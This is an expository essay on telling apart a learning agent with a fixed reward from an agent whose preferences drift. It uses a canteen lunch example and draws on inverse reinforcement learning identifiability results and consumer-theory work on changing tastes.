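# Telling a learner with a fixed reward from an agent whose reward drifts

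## Two explanations of the same changing choices

People's choices change over time, and anyone who wants to infer a person's values from their choices has to explain the change. The person may have wanted the same thing all along and gradually learned to choose it, or may have chosen well at every moment but come to want something else. The same sequence of choices can fit both explanations, which is a problem for economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers.

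In a hypothetical example, Ruth eats lunch five days a week for ten weeks at a works canteen that serves two dishes, lentil soup (option A) and hot curry (option B). In the first two weeks, she chooses the soup at nine of her ten lunches. She gradually chooses the curry more often, and in the last two weeks she has it at nine of her ten lunches. Over all 50 lunches, she chooses each dish 25 times.

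On the learning explanation, Ruth has always liked hot food better than mild, but she had never eaten this curry and expected it to be greasy. She tried it occasionally, found that it wasn't, and her choices came to match the preference she'd had from the start. On the drift explanation, she knew both dishes well before week one, preferred the soup, and was right to choose it. Then she tired of lentils and came to want the curry more. If a friend had talked her into the curry on day one, she would have had a better lunch if she was learning, but a worse one if her taste had yet to change.

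### Terms

A *reward* is a function that scores outcomes or actions by how much the agent wants them. Ruth's reward might be 2.2 points higher for the curry than for the soup. Her *felt reward* is the enjoyment she gets from one lunch, and it varies with the cook and the day.

A *belief* is something Ruth takes to be true, such as her week-one expectation that the curry will be greasy. Some of her beliefs are about the dish and others are about herself (she may not know whether she likes cardamom until she has eaten some). Either kind can be wrong while her reward stays fixed.

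A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each situation. For example, a policy might be to take the soup with probability 0.9 when both dishes are on the counter. The situation can include everything that has happened so far. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning person by a rule that turns the history of past actions and rewards into probabilities for the next action. (A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser has to discover.) A person following one unchanging rule of this kind can choose soup in week one and curry in week ten.

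Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the map from a reward to a policy a *planner*. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality, bias and learning. If Ruth is a learner, her planner includes her wrong first guess about the curry, her reluctance to try new dishes and how quickly she corrects herself. If her taste drifted, her planner is only "take what you want most today", and her choices change only because her reward changes.

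People are rarely perfectly consistent, so many models use *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

A larger β means less noise. With β = 1, a gap of 2.2 points gives odds of about nine to one, which matches Ruth's first fortnight if the soup has the higher reward and her last if the curry does. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that softmax alone is not a model of learning. They model a learner by putting the person's current estimate of the reward in the exponent and assuming that the estimate converges on the true reward. A softmax version of the drift explanation puts the current reward itself in the exponent, so "chooses optimally"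 means optimally up to this noise.

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best available policy. If the curry was always worth 2.2 points more than the soup, Ruth's regret from choosing soup 25 times is 55 points. A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per step that falls towards zero, as Ruth's would if she kept eating at the canteen forever and chose soup ever more rarely.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward from its observed behaviour. The canteen manager does this when she works out from Ruth's receipts which dish Ruth prefers and by how much. In the basic version, the researcher knows the environment and an optimal policy, and asks which reward makes that policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) credits this version to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

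### What the observer sees

The manager sees Ruth's choices and may also know the menu, the prices and whether the curry had sold out. She does not see what Ruth expected of the curry or how much Ruth enjoyed it. Chan et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. build this restriction into their models, in which the learner receives rewards but the observer sees only behaviour.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with *HorizonBench*, which tests whether AI assistants keep up with users whose preferences change. Real conversations contain no record of when or why a preference changed, and one history can fit several sequences of user states. They therefore chose a sequence of preferences first, then generated six months of artificial conversation from it.

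Two models are *observationally equivalent* when they assign the same probabilities to everything in the data considered (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006, give a similar definition). A quantity is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value of it. Both terms depend on which data are considered. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how econometricians use these terms, starts with what an observer could learn from unlimited data of the type available, then asks what that implies about the unknowns.

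Suppose, then, that a learning model and a drift model of Ruth agree on the probability of soup at every one of the 50 lunches. Relative to the receipts they are equivalent, and more receipts of the same kind would not help. Now add a free tasting of the curry on the first morning. A learner with a fixed liking for hot food should switch almost at once, while someone who already knew the curry and preferred soup should carry on as before, so the tasting separates these two models. (A determined defender of drift could reply that the tasting changed Ruth's taste. That is a new model, and it would need a test of its own.)

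Economists have a similar general result for random-utility models, in which a person's utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki showed in 2019 that two special cases, learning and persistent taste, are indistinguishable from the general model in static choice data, but that an analyst can characterise each using data on choices over time.

It is unrealistic to assume unlimited data, because Ruth lives through week one only once and nobody can replay it to check that the probability of soup really was 0.9. But the two models would remain tied even if an observer knew every daily probability exactly.

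Dufour and Hsiao count a feature as identifiable when all equivalent models give it the same value. If we consider only these two explanations of Ruth's choices, her preference for the curry in week ten is identifiable because it is the same in both, but her preference in week one isn't, because the explanations differ on it.

### How standard methods hide the question

Most inverse reinforcement learning excludes this problem by assuming, as Chan and colleagues put it, that people act noisily optimally for a set of stationary preferences. Under this assumption, a person has one reward, chooses near-optimally, and follows a policy that depends neither on the date nor on what they have already tried. Even measuring behaviour can rely on the policy being fixed. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) estimates a policy by counting how often the agent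 takes each action in each state over a long run, and these counts converge to the agent's policy only if it stays fixed.

Ruth bought 25 soups and 25 curries, so softmax with a fixed reward gives a gap of ln(25/25) = 0 and treats ten weeks of steady change as noise. The manager concludes that Ruth is indifferent and picks her lunch more or less at random. Both explanations contradict that. If Ruth was learning, she preferred the curry by 2.2 points every day. If her taste drifted, she had a strong preference at the start and a strong one at the end, and was indifferent only briefly in between.

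Allowing for human error doesn't by itself solve this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or biased people also assumed that the person's policy was fixed over time. They give the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they most enjoy thrillers. A recommender that treated those early choices as the viewer's actual preferences would misjudge the viewer.

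Most researchers who let behaviour change have relaxed only one half of the assumption. Chan and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the reward fixed and let the person learn. Others let the reward change and keep the agent near-optimal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that change as preferences, environments or tasks do. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an earlier method for animal behaviour that represents the reward as a smoothly changing blend of a few maps of what the animal seeks, on the view that goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. Applied to Ruth's receipts, a method from the first family would attribute the changing choices to learning, and one from the second would attribute them to a changing reward, because the researcher's choice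 of method already determines the kind of explanation.

People can easily switch from one explanation to the other without noticing. Chan and colleagues motivate their work by saying that preferences change with experience and time, especially when people are still learning what they like, and give the example of someone trying out ways to arrange a desk. But the reward parameters in their mathematics never change.

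### Two simpler ambiguities

Inverse reinforcement learning has other well-known ambiguities, and two of them are easy to confuse with this one.

One ambiguity is a matter of units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives on two scales, much as a price is the same in dollars or cents. Setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 removes this ambiguity. This doesn't work for a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Under softmax, doubling Ruth's reward gap changes her odds unless β halves too, so her choices determine only the product of the two. The choice of scale doesn't affect which dish she prefers.

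The other ambiguity comes from watching an agent in a single environment. Suppose soup tends to leave Ruth sleepy for her two o'clock meeting. When she takes the curry, the manager can't tell whether she likes the taste or wants to stay awake. Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much this leaves open. Let π(a|s) be the softmax policy in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that action a leads to state s′, γ the weight on the future and λ the amount of noise (the inverse of β). Then for any function v over states whatever, the reward

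$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces the observed policy, and v turns out to be the value the agent places on being in each state. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of them free. If Ruth can arrive at lunch alert or sleepy and has two dishes to choose from, the manager wants four rewards and has two probabilities to get them from.

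Observing choices under more varied conditions solves this problem. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The manager could hand out free coffee after lunch, so that neither dish makes Ruth sleepy, and see whether she still takes the curry. Amin and Singh find that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them, and that this number grows logarithmically.

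The cure works only if the agent's reward and way of choosing stay the same from one environment to the next, and either learning or drift could break that assumption. If the coffee arrives in week six and Ruth's choices shift, the manager could attribute the shift to the coffee, something Ruth learned, or a change in her taste. Armstrong and Mindermann class uncertainty about an agent's rationality as a separate kind of ambiguity, which may remain even after watching the agent in many more tasks. Deciding between learning and drift involves the same kind of ambiguity, but over time.

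### Learning and changing at once

Both explanations could be true of Ruth. She might try the curry, find it better than she expected, and then acquire a taste for chilli by eating it. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) mathematically models people like this, whose past choices both reveal their preferences and alter how those preferences develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews psychological evidence that acting on a preference can change it. It reports that this happens through learning and inference, most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. So by the definitions used here, some of what psychologists record as preference change may be learning.

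The results of the survey that Li and colleagues ran to make their artificial users realistic also fit both explanations. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the coming fortnight and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. Of the 470 planned events that happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% came with a large shift, meaning that between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. So stated preferences can move a long way in a couple of weeks, faster than Ruth's did. But people also find out what they like by trying new things. Someone who rates spicy food at 2 before a trip and at 6 after it may have changed, or may have learned on the trip that they already liked it.

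Learning and drift could both have contributed to the change in Ruth's choices. Under softmax, her choices depend on how much more she expects to like one dish than the other, and that gap moved by 4.4 points, from 2.2 in favour of the soup to 2.2 in favour of the curry. Suppose that in week one she really preferred the soup by 0.8 points and also underrated the curry by 1.4. By week ten she has corrected the mistake and really prefers the curry by 2.2. Learning then accounts for 1.4 points of the change and drift for the other 3.0, but any other split of the 4.4 would fit her receipts equally well.

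## How to build both explanations for any record of choices

Both explanations of Ruth's choices are easy to believe because her choices moved smoothly from soup to curry. But we can construct both explanations for any finite list of choices, however erratic. It takes a little algebra to construct an agent whose reward drifts and who would have made exactly those choices, and slightly more to construct a learner with a fixed reward who would have made the same ones.

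The record is $a_1, \dots, a_T$, where $a_t$ is the agent's choice on occasion $t$. The observer sees the choices and the menu but no outcomes. In a deliberately awkward example, Ruth has soup on Monday, curry on Tuesday, soup on Wednesday and Thursday, and curry on Friday.

### Drift: a new reward for every choice

To build the drifting agent, give her a fresh reward on each occasion, worth 1 for whatever she chose and 0 for everything else:

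$$R_t(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ruth wants soup on Monday and gets it, wants curry on Tuesday and gets it, and so on to Friday. Each choice is the single best option under that day's reward, so she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same 0-or-1 reward for a single unchanging policy, and pair it with a "greedy" planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. To extend this to a record over time, we only need to build a new reward for each date.

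The size of the reward, 1, is arbitrary. Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent always takes the best action, any positive reward for that action and zero for the others would produce the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the record whether Ruth mildly wanted curry on Tuesday or craved it.

Both explanations can also be built when choices have later consequences. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal for some reward. If the policy is deterministic, the reward constructed in the proof makes it the only optimal one.

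Now suppose the observer knows more than the choices themselves, and has the probability $p_t(a)$ of each option on each occasion. For a softmax agent, set

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_t(a) + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is any constant. Then $\exp(\beta R_t(a))$ equals $p_t(a)$ times $\exp(\beta c_t)$. That last factor is the same for every option, so it cancels in the softmax formula and leaves $p_t(a)$. (Every option needs a probability above zero, because softmax never gives exactly zero.) In Ruth's first fortnight, with β = 1, the soup gets log 0.9 = −0.1 and the curry log 0.1 = −2.3, which is the gap of 2.2 points again. Here the size of the gap does mean something, provided the observer knows β.

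If v is zero everywhere, Cao and colleagues' formula for agents who plan ahead gives this same reward, λ log π. An agent with this reward values every future state equally, so it doesn't matter how far ahead she looks. It also doesn't matter whether she foresees her own changes of taste, because next month's reward, built the same way, again gives every state a value of zero.

### Learning: a new belief for every choice

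We can build the learning agent from any fixed reward $R^*$. On each occasion, we give the agent, Ruth, an estimate $\hat R_t$ of $R^*$ that is highest for the option she chose. Ruth then takes the dish she believes is better, and something the observer didn't see explains each change of belief. Perhaps a colleague praised the curry on Tuesday morning, it felt heavy in her stomach that afternoon, and by Friday she had decided that the bread had caused the heaviness.

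The simplest estimate assigns 1 to the chosen dish and 0 to the other, the same numbers as the drifting reward. The only difference is that the numbers now describe Ruth's beliefs about her wants rather than the wants themselves. The softmax version works the same way. With the estimate in the exponent, as in the model by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, setting $\hat R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_t(a) + c_t$ reproduces every probability exactly.

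That formula does not contain $R^*$. Without an assumption linking the estimates to the true reward, the choices have the same probability whatever that reward is, so no amount of data on choices can distinguish between the candidates.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also contains an example in which the same numbers can be read as a drifting reward or as estimates of a fixed one. In the case without states, an observer of a no-regret learner can predict, at each step, a reward placed wholly on the learner's previous action. These predictions are the rewards from the drift construction, delayed by one step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use them to estimate the best action under a fixed reward, and prove that the reward lost by following them is at most the bound on the learner's own regret, plus 1.

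We can write the learner's estimate as the true reward plus an error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a similar split for rewards inferred from people's comparisons of pairs of items. The analyst can choose any candidate reward, subtract its contribution from what the comparisons show, and attribute the remainder to "defaults" that people have for each pair. The paper concludes that a Bayesian prior over rewards, a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not by itself recover the reward.

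For Ruth, the remainder is her error. Suppose her probability of choosing curry was 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 in the five successive fortnights, which fits her totals. With β = 1, the gap in favour of the curry that she acted on is the logarithm of the odds. Subtracting the true gap, whatever one assumes it to be, leaves the error:

| Fortnight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
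| Probability of curry | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gap she acts on | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Error if the true gap is 2.2 | −4.4 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Error if the true gap is −2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Error if the true gap is 10 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −10 | −8.9 | −7.8 |

Each receipt has the same probability whether the true gap is 2.2, −2.2 or 10. If it is 2.2, Ruth gradually learns to value the curry correctly. If it is −2.2, she was right about the soup in week one and has become less accurate since. If it is 10, she loves curry and still has most of her learning to do.

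Most people would call Ruth a learner only if she ended up right, and we can ensure this by choosing an $R^*$ that makes her last choice the best one. In the awkward week, curry was then always better, and Ruth was wrong on Monday, right on Tuesday, wrong on Wednesday and Thursday, and right again on Friday. If the record stopped on Thursday, the same method would give an $R^*$ under which soup was always better.

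Economists routinely explain choices by signals that nobody else saw. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, study several agents who choose repeatedly between two options while learning about the state of the world. They note that if each agent may have any private signals, the model fits all choice data, even when the agents share one utility function and update by Bayes' rule. They also require each choice to be strictly better than the alternative. Without that requirement, a permanently indifferent agent would fit any record without learning anything. The constructions for Ruth meet the requirement because the dish she chooses each day, soup or curry, is strictly the best by that day's numbers.

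The signals can also be simple. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask which sequences of actions a rational agent could have taken if the analyst knows her utility function but not her information. They show that any arrangement of signals that explains a sequence can be replaced by one in which each signal recommends an action and following it is her best choice. Ruth's unseen evidence on Tuesday can therefore be replaced by a recommendation to have the curry. The signals in their model don't depend on what the agent has done, but Ruth learns about the curry partly by eating it. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends their result to information that depends on past actions.

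### A "fixed" reward that depends on the date

Another construction explains the record without learning or drift. It gives Ruth a single reward that takes the date as an argument, so that $R(a,t) = 1$ if $a = a_t$ and 0 otherwise. This function never changes, and Ruth is never mistaken about it. She has always wanted to have soup on the Monday of that week, curry on the Tuesday, and so on, even years before the canteen opened.

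A fixed reward can also depend on the history of past choices instead of the date. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, which means having preferences that don't contradict each other. The agent could have a utility function that ranks the history that actually happened above every other. Armstrong and Mindermann's setting also allows this, since they remark in a footnote that a state can contain the whole history.

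The date-dependent reward is the drift construction written as a table with one row for each day. Ruth's reward changes daily if we treat each row as a separate reward, but it is fixed if we treat the whole table as one reward. So calling a reward "fixed" is meaningful only if we don't allow it to depend on the date or the full history.

Tests of consistency have the same problem. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that, in a world without chance, a policy is optimal for some value function over states if the preferences it reveals never form a cycle. But if each state includes the complete history, Ruth can never be in the same state twice, so her choices can't form a cycle and she passes the test whatever she does.

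A total ban on memory would rule out some ordinary fixed preferences. Ruth may want soup today because she had curry yesterday, which is a fixed preference for variety. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want from their routes and activities, also warns that when the analyst omits relevant circumstances, the inferred reward can absorb the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A workable rule is to let the reward depend on circumstances that can recur, such as the price or yesterday's lunch, but not on the date or the full history.

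This rule excludes the table of dates but still allows the learning construction, in which $R^*$ depends only on the dish and only the beliefs change.

### When learning must mean improvement

So far the learner can be wrong in any way at any time. Most people expect more from learning. The strictest requirement is that the agent's choices improve at every step, so one reward function must account for all the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a related problem, in which an observer watches a learner's successive policies and looks for a single reward that explains every update.

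None of the works named so far gives the condition for steady improvement in the form below, but it follows from standard results on linear inequalities. Write $p_t$ for the list of choice probabilities at time $t$ and $R$ for the list of rewards. The expected true reward at time $t$ is $R \cdot p_t$, which means multiplying each reward by its probability and adding up. Steady improvement requires

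$$R \cdot (p_{t+1} - p_t) > 0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Call each difference $p_{t+1} - p_t$ a step. A suitable $R$ exists exactly when there is no way to give the steps non-negative weights, not all zero, so that the weighted steps add up to zero. (Mathematicians know this as Gordan's theorem.)

Suppose $R$ rises at every step. If some such weighted sum were zero, its product with $R$ would also be zero. But that product is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of them positive, so the weighted sum cannot be zero. Conversely, suppose no weighted average of the steps is zero, and let $R$ be the average closest to zero. Every step then has a positive component along $R$, so $R$ rises at every step.

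With two dishes, the condition for steady improvement is that the probability of curry rises at every step or falls at every step. Ruth's path from 0.10 to 0.90 meets this condition, but a path of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 fails because the first step (+0.20) plus twice the second (-0.10) is zero.

Suppose the canteen adds a fish pie, and Ruth's probabilities for soup, curry and pie over three periods are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The steps between periods are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3). Both have a negative number in the soup position, so no weighting of them can add up to zero, and a fixed reward must exist. The weighted average closest to zero is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which can be shifted and rescaled to $R = (0, 1, 2)$. Under this reward, Ruth's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3.

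Plenty of other rewards also work. $R = (0, 0, 1)$ rewards only the pie, and gives expected rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. $R = (0, -1, 3)$ makes the curry the worst dish, even though Ruth's probability of choosing it went up in the second period. $R = (0, 3, 2.5)$ makes the curry the best dish, even though that probability went down in the third, and the expected reward still rises from 1.15 to 2.0 to 2.15. All the rewards that work rank the pie above the soup. If we assume steady improvement, we can therefore infer only this one comparison from the record, and not which dish is Ruth's favourite.

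The condition is also very easy to meet on a long menu. The weighted sum can't be zero if no step is a combination of the others. With $n$ dishes, there can be up to $n - 1$ such steps, so in a canteen with 20 dishes, almost any sequence of 20 policies would count as steady improvement for some fixed reward.

But some records can't be explained by any fixed reward, however long the menu is. Suppose that in a fourth period Ruth goes back to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Her three steps now add up to zero with a weight of 1 on each. No $R$ can work, including those that fitted the first three periods, because the last policy would have to be worth more than the first, and they are the same policy. The drift explanation still works, because Ruth's reward in the fourth period can be the one she had in the first. At β = 1, that reward is the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

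### Learners who are misled or unlucky

Learning can also explain Ruth's choices in all four periods, if her choices can sometimes get worse. Perhaps the pie was best all along, and in the fourth period she believed a false rumour about the fish. Or perhaps soup was best, and she was right at the start, was swayed for two periods by an enthusiastic colleague, and then recovered. Learning and drift can both explain any record only if the learner can be misled or unlucky.

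That isn't an absurd thing to allow. De Oliveira and Lamba give the example of a chief executive who can put money into a project in two rounds of 1 unit each. The project returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they don't. She pays for the first round and then pulls out, losing 1 whatever happens, when she could have stayed out and lost nothing. Critics might call her incompetent. But suppose her first information made good conditions 90% likely, so that paying for both rounds was worth 1.6 on average. If later news lowered the chance to 10%, carrying on would be worth −1.6, and pulling out at −1 was the better choice. de Oliveira and Lamba count a sequence as explained if a rational agent could have taken it with any positive probability, however small, so this kind of bad luck is enough. (With the utility function known, as here, some sequences can still be impossible for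 a Bayesian.)

Researchers who assume that people learn usually allow such setbacks too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that either the learner is no-regret or the total error in her estimates grows more slowly than the number of steps. Both conditions describe the long run, so no finite record can conflict with them. Whatever Ruth has done in 50 lunches, her average regret would still fall towards zero if she chose perfectly from the 51st onwards.

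Setting a numerical limit on regret changes that. If Ruth may lose at most 40 points over 50 lunches, she can't have preferred the curry by 2.2 points throughout, because her regret would be 55. She could still have preferred it by 1.5 points and misjudged how much she liked it, because her regret would then be 37.5.

The steady-improvement condition applies to Ruth's daily probabilities, but the manager sees only her receipts. If Ruth's probability of choosing curry rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 over three days, the chance of seeing soup, curry and then soup is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 13%. So even a learner who improves every day can produce receipts that go back and forth. If every dish always has a nonzero probability, a record of single choices can make steady improvement unlikely but can't rule it out.

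### The same past and different futures

Two models that both fit all 50 lunches may predict different choices for the 51st. The constructions stop at time $T$, so to predict later choices, each model needs a rule for its later rewards or estimates.

Suppose Ruth was learning, the true gap is 2.2 and her error has reached zero. Her probability of choosing curry then stays at 0.90. If instead her taste has been drifting by 1.1 points a fortnight and continues to do so, the gap grows to 3.3 over the next fortnight and the probability rises to 0.96. If the drift reverses at the same rate, the gap returns to 1.1 and the probability falls to 0.75.

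The manager could keep the receipts for another few fortnights and see which forecast does best. That would test the particular rules behind the forecasts, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent is learning or its reward is drifting, because a learner with a true gap of 10 whose error keeps shrinking by 1.1 points a fortnight also reaches 0.96.

A change of surroundings can separate the explanations more sharply. Cao and colleagues want to identify an agent's actual reward, not just any reward that fits, because a reward that reproduces behaviour in one environment may fail to predict it in another. Suppose Ruth moves to an office across town, where an unfamiliar kitchen offers lentil soup and hot curry. If her taste drifted, she still likes curry and orders it with probability 0.90 on the first day. If she had learned that the old kitchen's curry wasn't greasy, she knows nothing about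 the new kitchen's, and the probability may well be back at 0.10. But if she had learned that she likes cardamom, that knowledge still applies, and she starts at 0.90, as she would if her taste had drifted.

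## Fixed and changing tastes in consumer theory

Economists found a version of this ambiguity while studying how people spread their spending over time. In *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, Donaldson and Selden (1981) proved that some of the spending that changing tastes produce could also come from a single fixed utility function, the economist's version of a reward, which here scores combinations of purchases. Their data are much richer than Ruth's receipts, because the fixed utility function has to match what the consumer would buy at every set of prices and every income.

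### One budget and two explanations

Suppose Ruth has £100 to spend on lunches over three months, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the amounts of lunch she buys in each. In month one her utility is

$$U_1 = c_1^{0.2}\, c_2^{0.5}\, c_3^{0.3}$$

With this kind of utility function, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the best plan gives each month a share of the budget equal to its exponent, whatever lunches cost. Ruth therefore plans to spend £20, £50 and £30. She spends the first £20, but by month two her tastes have changed, and her utility for the remaining months is

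$$U_2 = c_2^{0.25}\, c_3^{0.75}$$

She has £80 left. She spends a quarter of it, £20, in month two and the other £60 in month three, so the canteen's accounts show £20, £20 and £60 for the three months.

A customer whose tastes never change and whose exponents are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 plans from the start to spend £20, £20 and £60, and does so. If the price of lunch doubles in month three, she and Ruth both still spend £60 that month and get half as much for it. No change in prices or the budget would make their spending differ. Donaldson and Selden show that a matching consumer with fixed tastes exists whatever Ruth's exponents are. The fixed consumer's first exponent is the same as Ruth's, and her other two are Ruth's month-two exponents multiplied by the share of the budget left after month one (here 0.8).

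Donaldson and Selden assume certainty, so neither customer has a mistaken belief to correct, and neither is learning. Their result compares changing tastes with fixed tastes. The fixed utility function depends on the date, since it gives month three a larger exponent than month two. But it is much less flexible than a table of daily wants, because the same three exponents have to account for spending at all prices.

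We also can't tell from the accounts whether Ruth saw the change coming. Economists call her naive if she makes the best plan by today's tastes and revises it when her tastes change. They call her sophisticated if she foresees the change and chooses the best of the plans she will actually follow. In this example, both kinds spend £20, £20 and £60.

### When a change of taste leaves a trace

Donaldson and Selden's theorem has two main conditions, plus some technical ones about smoothness. First, preferences must be *homothetic*, meaning a consumer with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Second, the division of income between periods must not depend on prices. Under these conditions, we can treat the Ruth of each month as a separate person with a fixed share of the income. The economist John Chipman proved in 1974 that a group of such people buys exactly what one consumer with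 a single utility function would buy.

Donaldson and Selden remark that, for practical purposes, the second condition limits tastes in every period but the last to the Cobb-Douglas form. When the condition does not hold, spending data alone can reveal a change of taste.

For example, suppose month-one Ruth moves money towards cheaper months, but still plans to divide whatever she leaves for later in the ratio 5 to 3. If month-one prices rise by 1%, she moves £1 to the later months, and month-two Ruth spends 25p of it in month two. If month-two prices rise by 1% instead, month-one Ruth treats this as a 0.625% rise in later prices, because she expects to spend five-eighths of the later money in month two. She therefore moves about 62.5p into month one. If Ruth had one homothetic utility function, the 25p and the 62.5p would have to be equal. An economist who saw her spending at enough different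 prices could therefore tell that no such function explains it.

Donaldson and Selden conclude that demand can neither confirm nor refute the general hypothesis that tastes change unless we substantially restrict the preferences people may have. They are right about the general hypothesis, since some taste changes can't be detected from demand, but demand can still refute particular hypotheses about how tastes change.

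Even in the Cobb-Douglas case, the manager could detect that Ruth's tastes change by asking her in month one how much she means to spend in month two. She would answer £50 and then spend £20. This test fails if Ruth is sophisticated, because she would correctly predict £20. But judging by her month-one tastes, she would still give up as much as £22 of her £100 to make the original plan binding. The customer with fixed tastes would pay nothing, because she will follow her plan anyway.

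A broken plan shows that something changed, but not that it was Ruth's taste. She could have learned in month two that the canteen would have a much better cook in month three. An offer to make the plan binding is more informative, because a learner would want to stay free to use what she finds out. (Choices by a whole population over time can also sometimes separate learning from taste change.)

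### Fixed tastes as a rule of method

If the data fit both fixed and changing tastes, economists could adopt whichever assumption is more useful. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They say that this can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how much it helps them explain. Economists who attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste tend to stop there and leave the rest to psychologists, while those who assume stable tastes have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

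To make this work, Stigler and Becker change what the utility function scores. In their theory, people don't want goods for their own sake. They want "commodities" such as good health or the enjoyment of music, which they produce themselves from goods, time and skill. The amount of music appreciation a person produces is

$$M = M(t_m, S_m)$$

where $t_m$ is time spent on music and $S_m$ is the skill built up by past listening, which they call *consumption capital*. As skill grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation costs less. People then consume more of it, as they would of anything that got cheaper.

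For Ruth, the commodity might be enjoyment of lunch. Suppose a £6 curry gives her one unit of enjoyment while she is new to chilli and two units once she is used to it. The price of a unit falls from £6 to £3, and she switches from soup to curry without any change in how much she wants enjoyment. This is a learning explanation, but she gains a skill rather than correcting a mistaken belief that the curry would be greasy. If a friend had talked her into the curry on day one, she would have had a worse lunch, as in the drift explanation, but also her first practice at eating it.

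Whether Ruth's reward changed therefore depends on what it scores. Her reward for dishes changed, but her reward for enjoyment didn't.

Stigler and Becker's strongest cases are those where assuming fixed tastes helps explain behavior. They explain heroin addiction by assuming that each dose reduces the euphoria the user gets from later ones. Suppose a user gets ten units of euphoria from ten doses, but later gets only half a unit from each dose. If the higher price of euphoria makes him cut back only to eight units, he now needs 16 doses. His heroin use has risen and his euphoria has fallen, though his tastes haven't changed. The theory also predicts that taxing a harmfully addictive good reduces addicts' use of it only a little, while taxing a beneficially addictive one, such as music, reduces it a lot.

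They treat habit as a way of saving on the cost of decisions. Suppose a shopper pays a cost C to search for the best price p, and the price she pays then rises by a fraction δ with each purchase until she searches again. To a close approximation, she should make

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases between searches. If a search costs £2, the item costs £4 and δ is 1%, she should search once every ten purchases. Someone watching the other nine might think she was attached to the shop.

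Stigler and Becker's account of advertising is closest to learning in the ordinary sense. An advertisement changes what people believe, correctly or incorrectly, a product will do for them, and so changes the price they think they are paying for the commodity they want. Stigler and Becker see no need to say that it also changes people's tastes.

### Can the rule be wrong?

The obvious objection is that this rule can fit any data and therefore explains none. Nobody observes consumption capital, so an economist can work backwards from Ruth's choices to whatever amount of it would explain them, just as we worked backwards to her errors. The editor of the *American Economic Review*, which published the paper, made a similar complaint in a letter to Stigler and Becker. The editor liked the paper but wrote that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to generate any refutable hypotheses.

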